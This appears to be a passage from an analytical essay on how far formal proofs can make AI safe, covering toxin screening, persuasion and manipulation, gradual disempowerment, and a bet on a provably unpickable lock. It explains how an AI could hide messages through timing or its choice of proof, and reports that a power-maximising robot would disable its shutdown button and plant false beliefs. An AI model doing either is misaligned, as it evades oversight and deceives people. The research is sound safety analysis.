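*CRC-Screen* (Najmul Hasan, 2026) tried to provide a proved limit on the error rate of a toxin screener, using a method called conformal risk control. Suppose a screener gives every protein a danger score, and we know the scores of 55 toxins. We set the threshold so that the screener misses only the lowest-scoring toxin. If a new toxin comes from the same population, its score is equally likely to take any of the 56 places in the combined ranking. The screener misses it only if it takes one of the bottom two places,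 so the chance of a miss is 2/56, or about 3.6 per cent.

In general, if the threshold misses m of n known toxins, the chance of missing a new one is at most (m + 1)/(n + 1). Even if a screener misses none of the 55, the bound is 1/56, or about 1.8 per cent. A bound of 0.1 per cent would require at least 999 known toxins.

But a new toxin may come from a different population. To allow for this, Hasan left out one biological family at a time, tested the screener on it, and added a penalty based on how much that family's scores differed from the others. The screener missed no toxins in any of the ten families, but the calculated limit on its average miss rate was between 24 and 49 per cent. This limit is not fully proved, because the penalty was an approximation that could be too small. The limit also does not cover orders designed to deceive the screener.

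Of these results, this one still comes closest to a formal guarantee about harmful sequences. Data on more toxins would help with the first part of the bound, but would not show that the next toxin resembles the known ones.

### Advice that no rule can judge

Bioweapon uplift from a chatbot mostly takes the form of advice. Let p₀ be the chance that a particular person succeeds in making a bioweapon without the AI system, and p₁ the chance with it. The uplift is p₁ − p₀, and a specification could require it to stay below some small number for every user and every conversation.

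Nobody can calculate either probability. Both probabilities depend on what the person already knows, how skilled they are in a laboratory, what equipment they have and who is helping them. An explanation of how a disease spreads might help a nurse protect patients. It might also help an attacker, or tell them nothing they hadn't already read in a textbook. Several answers could each be harmless alone but help an attacker when combined. So a verifier that sees only the text of an answer can't determine how much harm the answer does.

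A stricter rule that banned whole subjects would remove the need to model the user, but a program would still have to recognise those subjects in any wording or language. The rule would also deny help to doctors and vaccine researchers, who ask about many of the same things as attackers.

Engineers can prove some narrower properties, such as that every answer passes through a filter before the user sees it, or that only people with approved credentials can use a model's most advanced biological abilities. Both properties are boundary-enforceable. But as with the filter Melo and colleagues proposed, a proof wouldn't show that the filter judges answers correctly. These proofs also wouldn't apply to a model that people run on their own computers. NTI says most users of powerful biological AI models can access them without meeting anything like a guardrail.

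Developers therefore rely on experiments and expert judgement. They test whether a model can answer difficult questions about biology, and they ask specialists to try to get dangerous help from it. They also run uplift trials, in which volunteers write a plan or do a harmless laboratory exercise, because asking them to make a weapon would be unethical. Leading developers have published frameworks that call for stronger safeguards when a model reaches certain levels of ability.

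In a 2024 study for RAND, a US research organisation, Mouton and colleagues found no significant uplift in planning a biological attack, but warned that future systems might provide it. Models have improved so much since then that the result is poor evidence about current ones.

Small trials can also miss a large effect. Suppose 10 of 50 people complete a task without AI, and 15 of another 50 complete it with AI. The success rate rises from 20 to 30 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall of about 7 percentage points to a rise of about 27. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either side of the estimate would take about 570 people in each group. Even then, the result would apply only to that model, that task and people like the volunteers, who probably don't include a trained biologist with months to spend on an attack.

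## Persuasion in experiments and formal definitions

Trials of bioweapon uplift have to use harmless stand-ins for the real task, but researchers can study persuasion directly by asking an AI system to argue for a policy and measuring how far people's opinions move. Experiments with thousands of participants now give good estimates of the average effect. But a formal guarantee would need a limit on the effect of every message on every person, and a definition of manipulation that separates it from honest argument.

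### What the experiments found

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, had a conversation of two to ten turns with one of 19 language models, and then rated their agreement again. Across the conditions tested, the models moved opinions by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group.

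Telling a model to use facts and evidence worked better than telling it to be as persuasive as possible (10.6 points versus 8.3). Giving it personal information about the participant added less than half a point. With the most effective settings combined, the estimated effect was 15.9 points on average, and 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. Nearly 30 per cent of the AI's factual claims in those conditions were inaccurate.

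Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then compared AI with skilled people, in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They still lost:

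| Persuader | Average shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI held to human speed and message length | about 10 |
| AI | about 13 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters.

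AI can also change what people do. In a separate experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. It found no evidence that the effects on attitudes and on behaviour were correlated, so limiting how much an AI system changes people's opinions might not limit how much it changes their actions.

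Most of the effect on opinions fades. When the 2026 researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. But these were mostly single conversations on a topic, and it is unclear whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect. The EU's code of practice gives special weight to that kind of gradual influence.

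### Why an average is not a bound

An average shift of 13 points could mean that everyone moves 13 points, or that 26 people in 100 move 50 points and the rest don't move. A rule that nobody may move more than 20 points would hold in the first case but not in the second.

The experiments can't measure exactly how far the AI moved any one person, because the same person can't be observed both with and without the conversation. But some people clearly changed their minds. Among participants who had opposed the policy they were assigned, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders.

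Rare harms are even harder to rule out. Suppose 7,000 people talk to a chatbot and none comes to serious harm. We can then be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 0.043 per cent, which would still allow up to about 43,000 cases among 100 million users. This bound also assumes that the users resemble the participants, who in these studies had volunteered for paid online surveys.

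It also assumes that the chatbot stays the same. In the 2025 experiments, two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size shifted opinions by 8.6 and 11.8 points. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which replies would persuade people, and used it to choose from at least 12 candidates at each turn. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, at least as large as that of the weaker version of GPT-4o. Anyone with modest resources could do something similar, and the safeguards on a large company's chatbot would not apply to them.

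### Separating manipulation from persuasion

A specification can't simply forbid an AI system to change people's minds, because that would also rule out good teaching. Requiring truthfulness wouldn't be enough either. In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and a true statement can mislead. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who doesn't want you to board a plane and tells you about real recent crashes.

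They find four ingredients in existing definitions of manipulation. Each one requires a verifier to know something different about the listener:

| Ingredient | Meaning | What the verifier must know |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Influencing people would increase the system's reward in training | Which of the listener's beliefs, moods or habits affect the reward |
| Intent | The system acts as if it had planned the influence | How the system expects the listener to react |
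| Covertness | The listener is unaware of how the system is trying to change them | What the listener notices and understands |
| Harm | The influence leaves the listener worse off | What would have happened to the listener otherwise, and which outcome is better |

Incentive is the easiest element of manipulation to formalise. The diagram test for deception also applies to it, with a chain that runs from the system's action, through the person, to the system's reward. But a system may have an incentive to manipulate people and never act on it, or may manipulate them without one because it learned to imitate manipulative writing. It is also hard to decide what belongs in the diagram, because nobody knows how to cleanly separate a person's beliefs from their preferences.

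Tests for intent usually need access to the system's model of the world, which is hard to extract from a language model's weights. Covertness is no easier to measure. Researchers could ask people whether they noticed the influence, but people may misunderstand how the system works, or say yes because the question suggested it. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation, but warns that relying on it can backfire.

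Harm requires a comparison, and any choice of comparison can be disputed. If we compare readers of a news app with how they were before they used it, then every change counts as harm, even learning something true. If we compare them with how they would have been without the app, we have to decide whether they would have used a rival's app, seen stories in random order or read no news at all. Someone must then judge whether a reader whose politics have moved left or right is worse off.

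Counting all intentional influence as manipulation would avoid that judgement and be much easier to specify. But Carroll and colleagues point out that it would rule out a maths tutor, which is useful only because it changes what students believe.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) still relies on covertness, defining AI manipulation as covertly steering someone's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from them. It measures how much people's beliefs change to test whether an interface that discloses manipulation protects them. Belief change is a sensible measure when the researchers have planted the hidden objective themselves, but it wouldn't work as a specification, because honest arguments change beliefs too.

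Carroll and colleagues concentrate on systems that manipulate people without their designers wanting it. When a political campaign deliberately uses AI to deceive voters, incentive and intent are clear because the campaign wrote the instructions. A verifier would still have to determine whether the influence is covert and harmful.

### Taking away the incentive

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a way to train a system without first deciding which opinions people ought to have. They call part of the world *delicate* if, like people's political beliefs, it is hard to write a reward for and easy to influence deliberately. Their method removes any reward the system would gain by changing the delicate part.

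Suppose a news app shows a reader one story today and one tomorrow, and earns a point for each click. A balanced story has a 50 per cent chance of a click today and does not change the reader's tastes. An angry story has a 40 per cent chance today but gives the reader a taste for anger, which the app can exploit tomorrow for a 90 per cent chance of a click.

| Story shown today | Ordinary expected score | Path-specific score |
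|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |
| Angry | 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3 | 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 |

The angry story gets the higher ordinary score. The path-specific score calculates tomorrow's clicks using the tastes the reader would have developed after a default action, here showing the balanced story. The angry story then gains nothing from changing the reader's tastes, so the app shows the balanced one.

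Let U(a, z) be the total reward when the system takes action a and the delicate state is z, and let Z(a) be the delicate state that follows action a. Ordinary training maximises U(a, Z(a)). Path-specific training maximises U(a, Z(d)), where d is the default action. Farquhar and colleagues prove that this removes the incentive to control the delicate state. They show that such an incentive requires a chain in the diagram from the system's action through the delicate state to its reward, and that the new objective cuts every such chain.

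This theorem requires surprisingly little accuracy from a model of the listener. The designers have to forecast how people's tastes would develop under the default, and experiments generally can't confirm the resulting score over more than one step without further assumptions. But even an inaccurate forecast removes the incentive, as long as the forecast doesn't depend on the system's action.

A system can still change people without having any incentive to. Farquhar and colleagues therefore need a further condition, *stability*, which means that side effects on the delicate state are unlikely to be bad. They tested their method in a simulated recommendation service where users became more interested in whatever they saw. The method slowed the drift in users' preferences but didn't stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift.

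Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs might be relatively stable, since most people can think critically and hear from many sides. That may be too optimistic, because Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which people's political views shifted after conversations with general-purpose chatbots. Farquhar and colleagues also say that an example can show a system is unstable, but proving stability is an open problem. To prove it for a chatbot, we would need a model of how people react to what they read.

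### A model that allows any reaction

Hatfield-Dodds objected specifically that nobody could build *non-vacuous* sound models. A commenter on *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI* who broadly agreed with Hatfield-Dodds asked Ammann to sketch a sound over-approximation of human psychology.

A sound but vacuous model of human reactions is easy to write. For each message m, let R(m) be the set of reactions that the model allows. If R(m) contains every possible human reaction, the model is sound. But a verifier that uses this model has to allow for the possibility that "good morning" drives the reader to violence, so it can't prove that any message is safe.

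A useful model would have to rule something out. It could not rule out a single conversation turning an opponent of a policy into a supporter, because 48 per cent switched sides. A rule that no conversation moves anyone by more than 60 points may hold for most people on most topics, but the only evidence for it would come from samples, and one exception would make the model unsound.

Ammann's idea of relying on large numbers of people helps less with persuasion than with electricity demand. A million people who talk to the same chatbot may all hear the same argument, so its effects add up instead of averaging out. Researchers can estimate the average effect of current arguments, but those estimates don't give an upper bound on the effect of an argument that a more capable system might find later.

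No candidate exists for a tight and sound model of human psychology, and the experiments have already ruled out some of the simplest models. Nobody has proved that a tight and sound model is impossible.

### Limiting the channel

Another commenter replied to the challenge with a much simpler model, in which people are safe from any attack that conveys fewer than N bits. Engineers would then limit how much the AI can communicate, without having to predict how anyone will react.

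Ammann's one-bit limit applies to an AI that must prove its answer both correct and unique. If k answers are acceptable, the AI has k + 1 options, including declining to answer. Since b bits can distinguish 2^b possibilities, the limit becomes log₂(k + 1) bits. With 1,023 acceptable answers, the limit is 10 bits per answer. A hundred such answers could convey 1,000 bits, enough for a hidden message of about 125 characters at 8 bits each.

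The proof works even with the vacuous model of psychology, because an AI with k + 1 options can cause at most k + 1 different reactions to a question, however strangely people react. It can't search through millions of phrasings for one that would manipulate a particular reader.

But the limit applies to how many options the AI has, and one of them could still be disastrous. If engineers ask whether a dam design has a fatal flaw and the AI declines to answer, they might wrongly conclude that the design is safe. The commenter also admitted that nobody knows a good value for N, and suggested separate limits for different periods, since 1,000 hostile bits in a minute may be more dangerous than 1,000 over a year.

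The limit also has to cover everything people can observe. If the AI can choose to answer after any whole number of seconds from 1 to 1,024, its timing alone can convey 10 bits, so the system should release every answer at a fixed time. It should also hide the proofs from people, because one correct answer can have many valid proofs, and the AI could encode a message in its choice of proof. If several copies of the AI can coordinate, their bits have to count towards the same total.

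Some tasks fit these conditions well. If an AI is asked for the prime factors of 8,051 in ascending order, the only correct answer is 83 and 97. A yes-or-no question in mathematics also works. Many practical tasks have several good answers, but engineers can sometimes add a rule that picks one. For a school timetable, they could ask for the one with the fewest gaps and break ties alphabetically. The AI would then have to prove that no other valid timetable has fewer gaps, which can be much harder than proving that its own timetable is valid.

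Omohundro argues that an AI that accepts only formal problem specifications, and returns solutions with proofs, could solve any problem people want solved as well as an AI agent could. This is plausible for chip design, where the specification already exists, but much less so for helping a patient understand a diagnosis, because nobody can write a formal specification of a good explanation.

Conversation also has far too many acceptable replies. Suppose a reply has 294 words, the average for the AI in the 2026 experiments, and each word has one equally good alternative. There are then 2^294 acceptable replies, so a single message could carry about 294 bits. A rule that picked the best reply would return the limit to one bit, but it would need a formal definition of "best", including what counts as manipulation.

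Capping the length and speed of messages is more practical. Both caps are boundary-enforceable, so engineers could prove that a chatbot never exceeds them. When the researchers imposed such caps on average, the AI's effect fell by 4.2 points. But the AI still moved opinions by about 10 points with messages of around 55 words, and a proof about message length would not show how far the next reader's opinion might move.

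A tighter option lets the chatbot choose only from replies that people have checked in advance. With 1,023 replies and the option of staying silent, it could convey at most 10 bits per turn, or 100 bits in ten turns. That could work for a bank's help desk, where most customers ask similar questions. The checkers would still have to consider, without a model of the customer, whether replies that are harmless on their own could mislead someone in combination.

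## Gradual disempowerment in models of human power

A bank can limit its chatbot to approved replies and still let AI decide who gets a loan. If enough banks, newspapers and government offices hand decisions to AI in this way, people could lose control of their institutions without any AI system breaking a rule. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that the loss could become permanent. Other researchers have tried to define human power precisely enough for an AI system to protect it, but their definitions work only in toy worlds so far and miss some of what people mean by influence.

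### Why institutions serve people

People steer their institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. Institutions also need people's work and thought to function, and Kulveit and colleagues think the influence this gives people may matter more. This influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Firms therefore mostly make what workers want to buy. If AI did the work more cheaply, workers would receive less money, and firms would have less reason to make things for them. A company that kept human managers might lose business to one that used AI instead. Young people would have less reason to train for jobs that AI might soon do, which would make employers rely on AI more.

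Culture has depended on people too. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them, but AI systems that write and recommend content or keep people company could spread ideas without that limit. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody and manipulative persona called Sydney. Stories about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of text can now produce similar behaviour in other companies' systems.

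Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Rentier states, which get most of their income from sources such as oil, depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A government that taxed mainly AI companies and used AI for policing could ignore its citizens even more easily.

These changes can reinforce one another, since companies that profit from AI can spend the money on lobbying and advertising. Some remedies also move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI and pays everyone an income, citizens become more dependent on a state that depends less on them. All of this can happen without any AI system seeking power, as long as managers, officials and customers follow their own incentives.

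### Would people let it happen?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* disputes that gradual disempowerment is a separate risk. It argues that the scenarios mostly depend on misaligned AI, leave a few people in charge, or are less plausible than an AI takeover or a coup. It makes a partial exception for AI that is somewhat misaligned but doesn't seek power.

The first part of this objection is weak, because an AI system can do exactly what a company wants while the company does what its customers would hate. The second part is stronger, because Kulveit and colleagues don't show that the owners of AI would lose control along with everyone else. But this makes little difference to formal verification, because every system could be following its instructions whether or not the owners keep control.

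Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. People have fought over new technologies before, and he expects them to do so again. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance, but they expect AI surveillance to weaken protest and competition to put countries that hold back at a disadvantage. Jedlička's criticism gives some reason to think a smooth decline is less likely, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. A sound model of society would have to allow for resistance either succeeding or failing.

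Economists add that workers can get richer as their share of income falls. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that in all twelve industrialised economies it covers, labour's share is above the level that would maximise wages. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) derives separate thresholds for wages and labour's share. Let σ measure how easily firms can replace workers with AI, and let α be the share of income that goes to physical capital such as buildings. More AI raises wages if σ is below 1/α, and lowers labour's share if σ is above 1.

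Suppose σ is 2, and workers, AI and physical capital each start with a third of income. If the amount of AI grows ninefold and nothing else changes, wages rise by about 26 per cent, but workers' share of income falls to a sixth. Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of outcome relative disempowerment, in which people prosper but direct less and less of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford basics such as land and energy. Rising wages are good evidence against absolute disempowerment but not against relative disempowerment.

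*Resolving the automation paradox* points out that Norway, a democracy that invests its oil profits in a public fund, is a counterexample to the argument about rentier states. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, so its example suggests that countries should act early. *Position* (2026) similarly argues that governments should pass its proposed "token tax" on AI before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. However, the tax would make the state depend more on AI for its revenue.

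### Sixty points without a breach

Suppose people make all the decisions in a country's 1,000 institutions. A law then lets each institution hand over at most one percentage point of its decisions to AI per month. Engineers could write software to enforce this limit and prove that it does so. Yet after 60 months, AI could be making 60 per cent of the decisions at every institution.

The arithmetic is easy to fix. The water tank's rule worked because it depended on the room left below the rim. A law could likewise cap a(t) at 20 for every institution, so the average could never exceed 20.

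Making the cap effective is much harder. A hospital could stay below 20 per cent while letting AI make every decision about who gets treated. A manager who approves all of an AI system's recommendations without reading them would count as a human decision-maker. And a new company that is run entirely by AI and isn't one of the 1,000 could take customers from those that comply. No single step in this process is an obvious one to ban, since many would make services cheaper or better.

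People also disagree about what counts as losing influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats influence as the practical ability to shape important goals, challenge decisions and change the arrangements that govern AI. By that standard, humans could have firm control of an institution where AI makes 60 per cent of the decisions but not of one where it makes 10 per cent. The paper scores human agency from 0 to 1, but the score does not show how influence is distributed among people or which decisions they can still contest.

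It also points out that disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost influence and have no realistic way to regain it. A run-time monitor can't observe this, because people might still regain influence after any length of time without it. A rule that people can reverse any delegation within 30 days would be a different property, and easier to check.

### Counting the goals a person can reach

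Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose that AI systems should try to increase human power directly. They define power as the ability to reach many different goals, whatever the person actually wants. A goal is a set of states of the world that would satisfy the person. If V(g) is the probability that someone pursuing goal g would reach it, their power in bits is

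W = log₂ Σ V(g)²

where the sum covers every goal they might have. Someone who can choose between four certain outcomes has log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Squaring the probabilities rewards reliability. A choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, is worth log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

The system combines people's scores, W, by adding up 2^(−W) for everyone, and it acts to keep the total low now and later. Helping someone with little power therefore lowers the total more than helping someone who already has a lot. The system favours actions that score well but doesn't always choose the highest-scoring one, in case the metric leaves out something important.

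Heitzig and Potham tested this on a small simulated grid, with one robot and one human behind a locked door. The robot didn't know which square the human wanted to reach. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that a system can be useful without knowing what someone wants, but it is very little evidence about gradual disempowerment, because the grid had no institutions and only one person.

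They also worked out by hand what such a robot would do in other simple situations. It would avoid offering people more options than they could handle, and it would sometimes ask them to confirm an order. But it would usually disable a button that destroyed it, because destroying it would permanently deprive people of its help. It might also give people false beliefs about each other if those beliefs helped them reach their goals. Many people would regard disabling the button and creating false beliefs as a loss of human control, even though both would raise the robot's measure of human power.

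In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) justify the metric more rigorously by proving that a set of axioms largely determines its formula. The axioms include, for example, that all goals count equally and that power in unrelated parts of life adds up. These theorems support the choice of metric but don't establish what any AI system will do to people.

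Heitzig and Potham warn that the most obvious safety specification based on the metric, that total human power never falls, may be impossible to satisfy. For instance, someone who makes an irreversible choice between four careers goes from 2 bits of power to 0, whatever the AI does.

The metric can also favor sacrificing a minority. In the 2025 version, no gain to one other person can make up for taking away somebody's last choice between two options, but gains to two others can. Suppose three people have 1 bit each, for a total of ½ + ½ + ½ = 1.5. If one drops to 0 bits and the others rise to 3, the total becomes 1 + ⅛ + ⅛ = 1.25, which counts as better because it is lower. The 2026 paper shows how to prevent this by adding up 2^(−ξW) instead, with a larger ξ. To rule out such a trade against any gains to eight billion others, ξ would have to be about 33, and the system would then give almost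 no weight to anyone except the least powerful.

Elections cause a worse problem, because abolishing one can raise everyone's score, other things being equal. Suppose millions of people vote between two parties and nobody can predict the winner. However one person votes, each party has about a 50 per cent chance of winning, so the election contributes log₂(¼ + ¼) = −1 bit to that person's score. If a known ruler replaced the election for good, one outcome would have probability 1 and the other 0, which would contribute 0 bits. Heitzig and Potham mention in a footnote that one could also measure the power of groups, which can decide an election together. That would help, but somebody would have to choose the groups.

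All these scores depend on a model of how people behave. The 2025 version assumes that people act partly out of habit, otherwise choose better actions more often than worse ones, and have fixed beliefs about what others will do. If the model overstates people's abilities, the system will overestimate their power. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this danger of "wishful thinking" and call for independent attempts to break their approach. A guarantee would need a sound model of human behaviour, and nobody has a useful one even for a single conversation.

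### Helping one person at another's expense

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, prove a result about how small losses of influence add up. In their setting, an AI assistant helps one user while a bystander shares the same space. They measure the bystander's influence by how much the bystander's actions affect what happens next. If four equally likely moves lead to four different places, the bystander has 2 bits of influence. If the assistant has arranged things so that every move leads to the same place, the bystander has none.

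An action is a trade-off if, compared with what a reference assistant would do, it gives the user more influence and the bystander at least δ bits less. If the assistant takes η more trade-offs than the reference (with later ones counting for less), the bystander loses at least ηδ bits from them. The theorem is that the bystander ends up worse off if ηδ is larger than any gains from the assistant's other actions. For example, if η is 20 and δ is 0.1, the bystander loses at least 2 bits, which outweighs gains of 1.5 bits. The argument is simple addition, but it explains how an assistant can disempower someone through many small favours to someone else.

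Yang and colleagues then trained assistants on 400 random layouts of a five-by-five grid. In 27 to 96 per cent of layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities and training objective, the bystander had less influence than if the assistant had acted at random. With assistants that could freeze the bystander for three turns, the rate was 96 per cent when they tried to infer the user's goal and help with it, but 27 per cent when they tried to increase the user's influence.

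Rewarding the assistant for both people's influence increased the bystander's influence in 52 per cent of the 106 layouts where the assistant had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user reached fewer goals. Designers would also have to decide how much each person's influence counts, and a real society has millions of bystanders.

### Models of whole societies

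Several papers from 2026 model larger groups. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) uses game theory to study when people check an AI system's work and when they rely on it without checking, and how a whole society can get locked into habits that suit each individual. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews models with more positive results, including some in which AI delegates spread influence more evenly and satisfy minorities more often.

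*The enrichment paradox* (2026) models how people's abilities change as they depend on AI. With the same settings, people can keep or lose their abilities, depending on how capable they were at the start. The paper uses both equations for an average person and a simulation of many different people. The equations predict a larger loss because they leave out the people who stay capable while others decline. These models help identify which assumptions matter, but they don't give a bound on what a real society might do.

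*AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) comes closest to the form a verifier would need. It describes society with six components: people and their institutions, AI systems, resources, possible decisions, limits on delegation, and a graph of which decisions depend on which others. A function g maps the present state of society to the next one. To prove anything about a real country, someone would have to write down g, or at least a sound over-approximation of it.

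### Voting rules and vote counts

Omohundro is more optimistic about formalising society. In their 2024 post *Provably Safe AI*, he and Ben Goldhaber say that engineers can formalise the rules of social interaction and design provably effective replacements for today's money, contracts and voting. Wei Dai, who has worked on provable security in cryptography, doubted in the comments that they could formalise social systems and their desirable properties with the current understanding of human values, because cryptographers had needed decades to define much simpler concepts.

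Omohundro replied that society could start with precise versions of mechanisms such as prediction markets, where people bet on future events, and quadratic voting, where each extra vote on an issue costs more than the last. Dai considered this much less ambitious and therefore more feasible, but said it would leave many dangers unaddressed. Omohundro answered that it was only a first stage, and that secure hardware could eventually put absolute limits on computing power and even on economic competition.

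Dai is right that running a voting system correctly is very different from keeping society under human control. But Omohundro's later stage addresses part of the problem. Suppose all 1,000 institutions want to keep people in charge, but each fears losing business to the others. One of the provable contracts Tegmark and Omohundro proposed could remove that fear. The institutions would still have to agree on the limit, and the contract wouldn't bind anyone who refused to sign.

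Ammann also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. In *Safeguarded AI*, a 2026 research plan for the British funding agency ARIA, she worries that institutions might adopt new AI tools and lose the channels people use to keep those institutions roughly in line with their interests. She also asks how the people affected by a safety specification can have a legitimate say in it. The plan treats both as open problems that need social scientists as well as mathematicians.

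Engineers can already prove narrower properties. For a vote count, they could prove that after i ballots, the candidates' totals plus the number of invalid ballots equal i, and that each valid ballot has added one vote to the candidate it names. The proof is an induction over the ballots, and it holds for any number of voters. Similar rules could protect other channels of human influence, but each leaves something important out:

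| Property engineers could prove | What the proof leaves out |
|---|---|
| The software counts every recorded ballot exactly once | Whether voters could choose freely, and whether the winner has any real power |
| AI loses its authority over a task after a year unless a named official renews it | Whether the office could still do the task without AI |
| AI can't spend more than a set amount without two people's approval | Whether those people understand what they are approving |
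| AI makes at most 20 per cent of a ministry's logged decisions | Which decisions matter most, and who advises the people making the rest |

Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to work mostly as stopgaps. The more a limit costs, the more companies gain by getting around it. A country that gives up a lot of growth to keep people in charge may also lose ground to one that doesn't.

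## Expert judgement from a survey, a bet and a funding programme

Many of the systems that advocates of formal guarantees have in mind do not exist yet. Until they do, the main evidence about whether they are feasible is what well-informed people think and what those people are willing to spend money on.

### Asking the specialists

In 2026, Gopal Sarma, Rachel Steratore, Sunny Bhatt and Geoffrey Irving surveyed formal methods specialists on which applications are important and tractable. Specialists can judge tractability well, since someone who has spent years verifying a kernel knows which parts were hard. They have no special knowledge of how dangerous a pathogen is or how easily voters change their minds, so their views on importance deserve less weight.

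A survey's result also depends on who answers. Suppose researchers write to 200 specialists, half of whom think proofs can make AI much safer. If 60 of the optimists reply but only 20 of the sceptics, 75 per cent of the replies will be optimistic. Writing to 2,000 people wouldn't help if the two groups still replied at those rates. A survey of specialists also misses most people who decided early on that formal methods were a dead end, because they didn't go on to specialise in them.

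*The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* (Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol, 2020) collected answers to 30 questions from 130 prominent experts, including three winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. The survey was run to mark the anniversary of a formal methods conference, so it probably drew few people who had given up on the subject. It is also too old to be much evidence of how AI has changed the effort a proof takes.

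A broader group has different priorities. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked 53 AI specialists to rate research areas from 1 to 5 for importance and tractability, and multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score. Practical evaluation and monitoring scored higher than theoretical work, and six of the ten most promising areas were about better tests for dangerous capabilities. But people who test AI systems for a living may favour tests for much the same reasons that verification specialists favour proofs.

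The exact order means little, because few people rated each area. Only four rated tests of AI's hacking abilities, and their ratings averaged 4.50 for importance and 4.25 for tractability, for a score of 19.13. Monitoring of AI agents scored 19.70. If one of the four had rated tractability a point higher, the hacking tests would have scored 20.25 and ranked above monitoring. *AI Security Priorities*, which ranked formal verification ninth in importance, also relied on a small group, with 14 people at the workshop that refined and scored its list.

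These surveys are useful for deciding what to work on next but much less useful for predicting whether something will work, because a tractability rating of 4 out of 5, unlike a bet, doesn't specify a probability or a date.

### Ten thousand dollars on a lock

In 2024, Goldhaber and Omohundro published a list of 14 projects that could advance provably safe AI. The eighth was a mechanical lock proved impossible to pick. Zac Hatfield-Dodds replied that either nobody would attempt it or the attempt would fail at the design stage, in manufacture or when someone picked the lock. He staked $10,000 against $1,000 from Ben Goldhaber, who co-wrote the GSAI paper.

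A lock is a good choice because it is about the simplest physical object that has to resist an intelligent attacker. It has few moving parts, engineers understand the mechanics, and nobody has to model a human mind or a living cell. Giving the lock to expert pickers also provides a clear test. Hatfield-Dodds called the project "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach".

A timing attack on a password finds one letter at a time, much as a lock picker opens an ordinary door lock one pin at a time. A row of spring-loaded pins stops the lock's cylinder from turning until the key lifts each pin to the right height. Because no lock is perfectly made, one pin usually catches before the others when someone tries to turn the cylinder without the key. The picker lifts that pin until it no longer catches, then moves on to the next. With five pins and ten possible heights for each, there are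 100,000 possible keys, but the picker has to try at most 50 heights.

Omohundro suggests physically separating the part of the lock that reads the key from the part that checks it. The picker would then learn only whether the whole key was right. To prove this, the designers would need a sound model of real metal parts, including how they bend, wear and vary between copies, and would have to show that no movement useful to the picker gets back to the keyhole.

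They would also have to define picking. One commenter asked whether an electronic key with adjustable cuts and pressure sensors would count as a pick. Another thought a good definition was a large part of the problem. The bet requires a design with at least a thousand possible keys, and someone trying one every ten seconds could try a thousand in under three hours. Anyone writing a proof would have to either count that as picking and rule it out, perhaps by requiring many more keys, or explain why it doesn't count.

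The main terms are:

- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 unless someone has formally verified a lock design, the proof covers mechanical picking, and at least three consistent copies exist.
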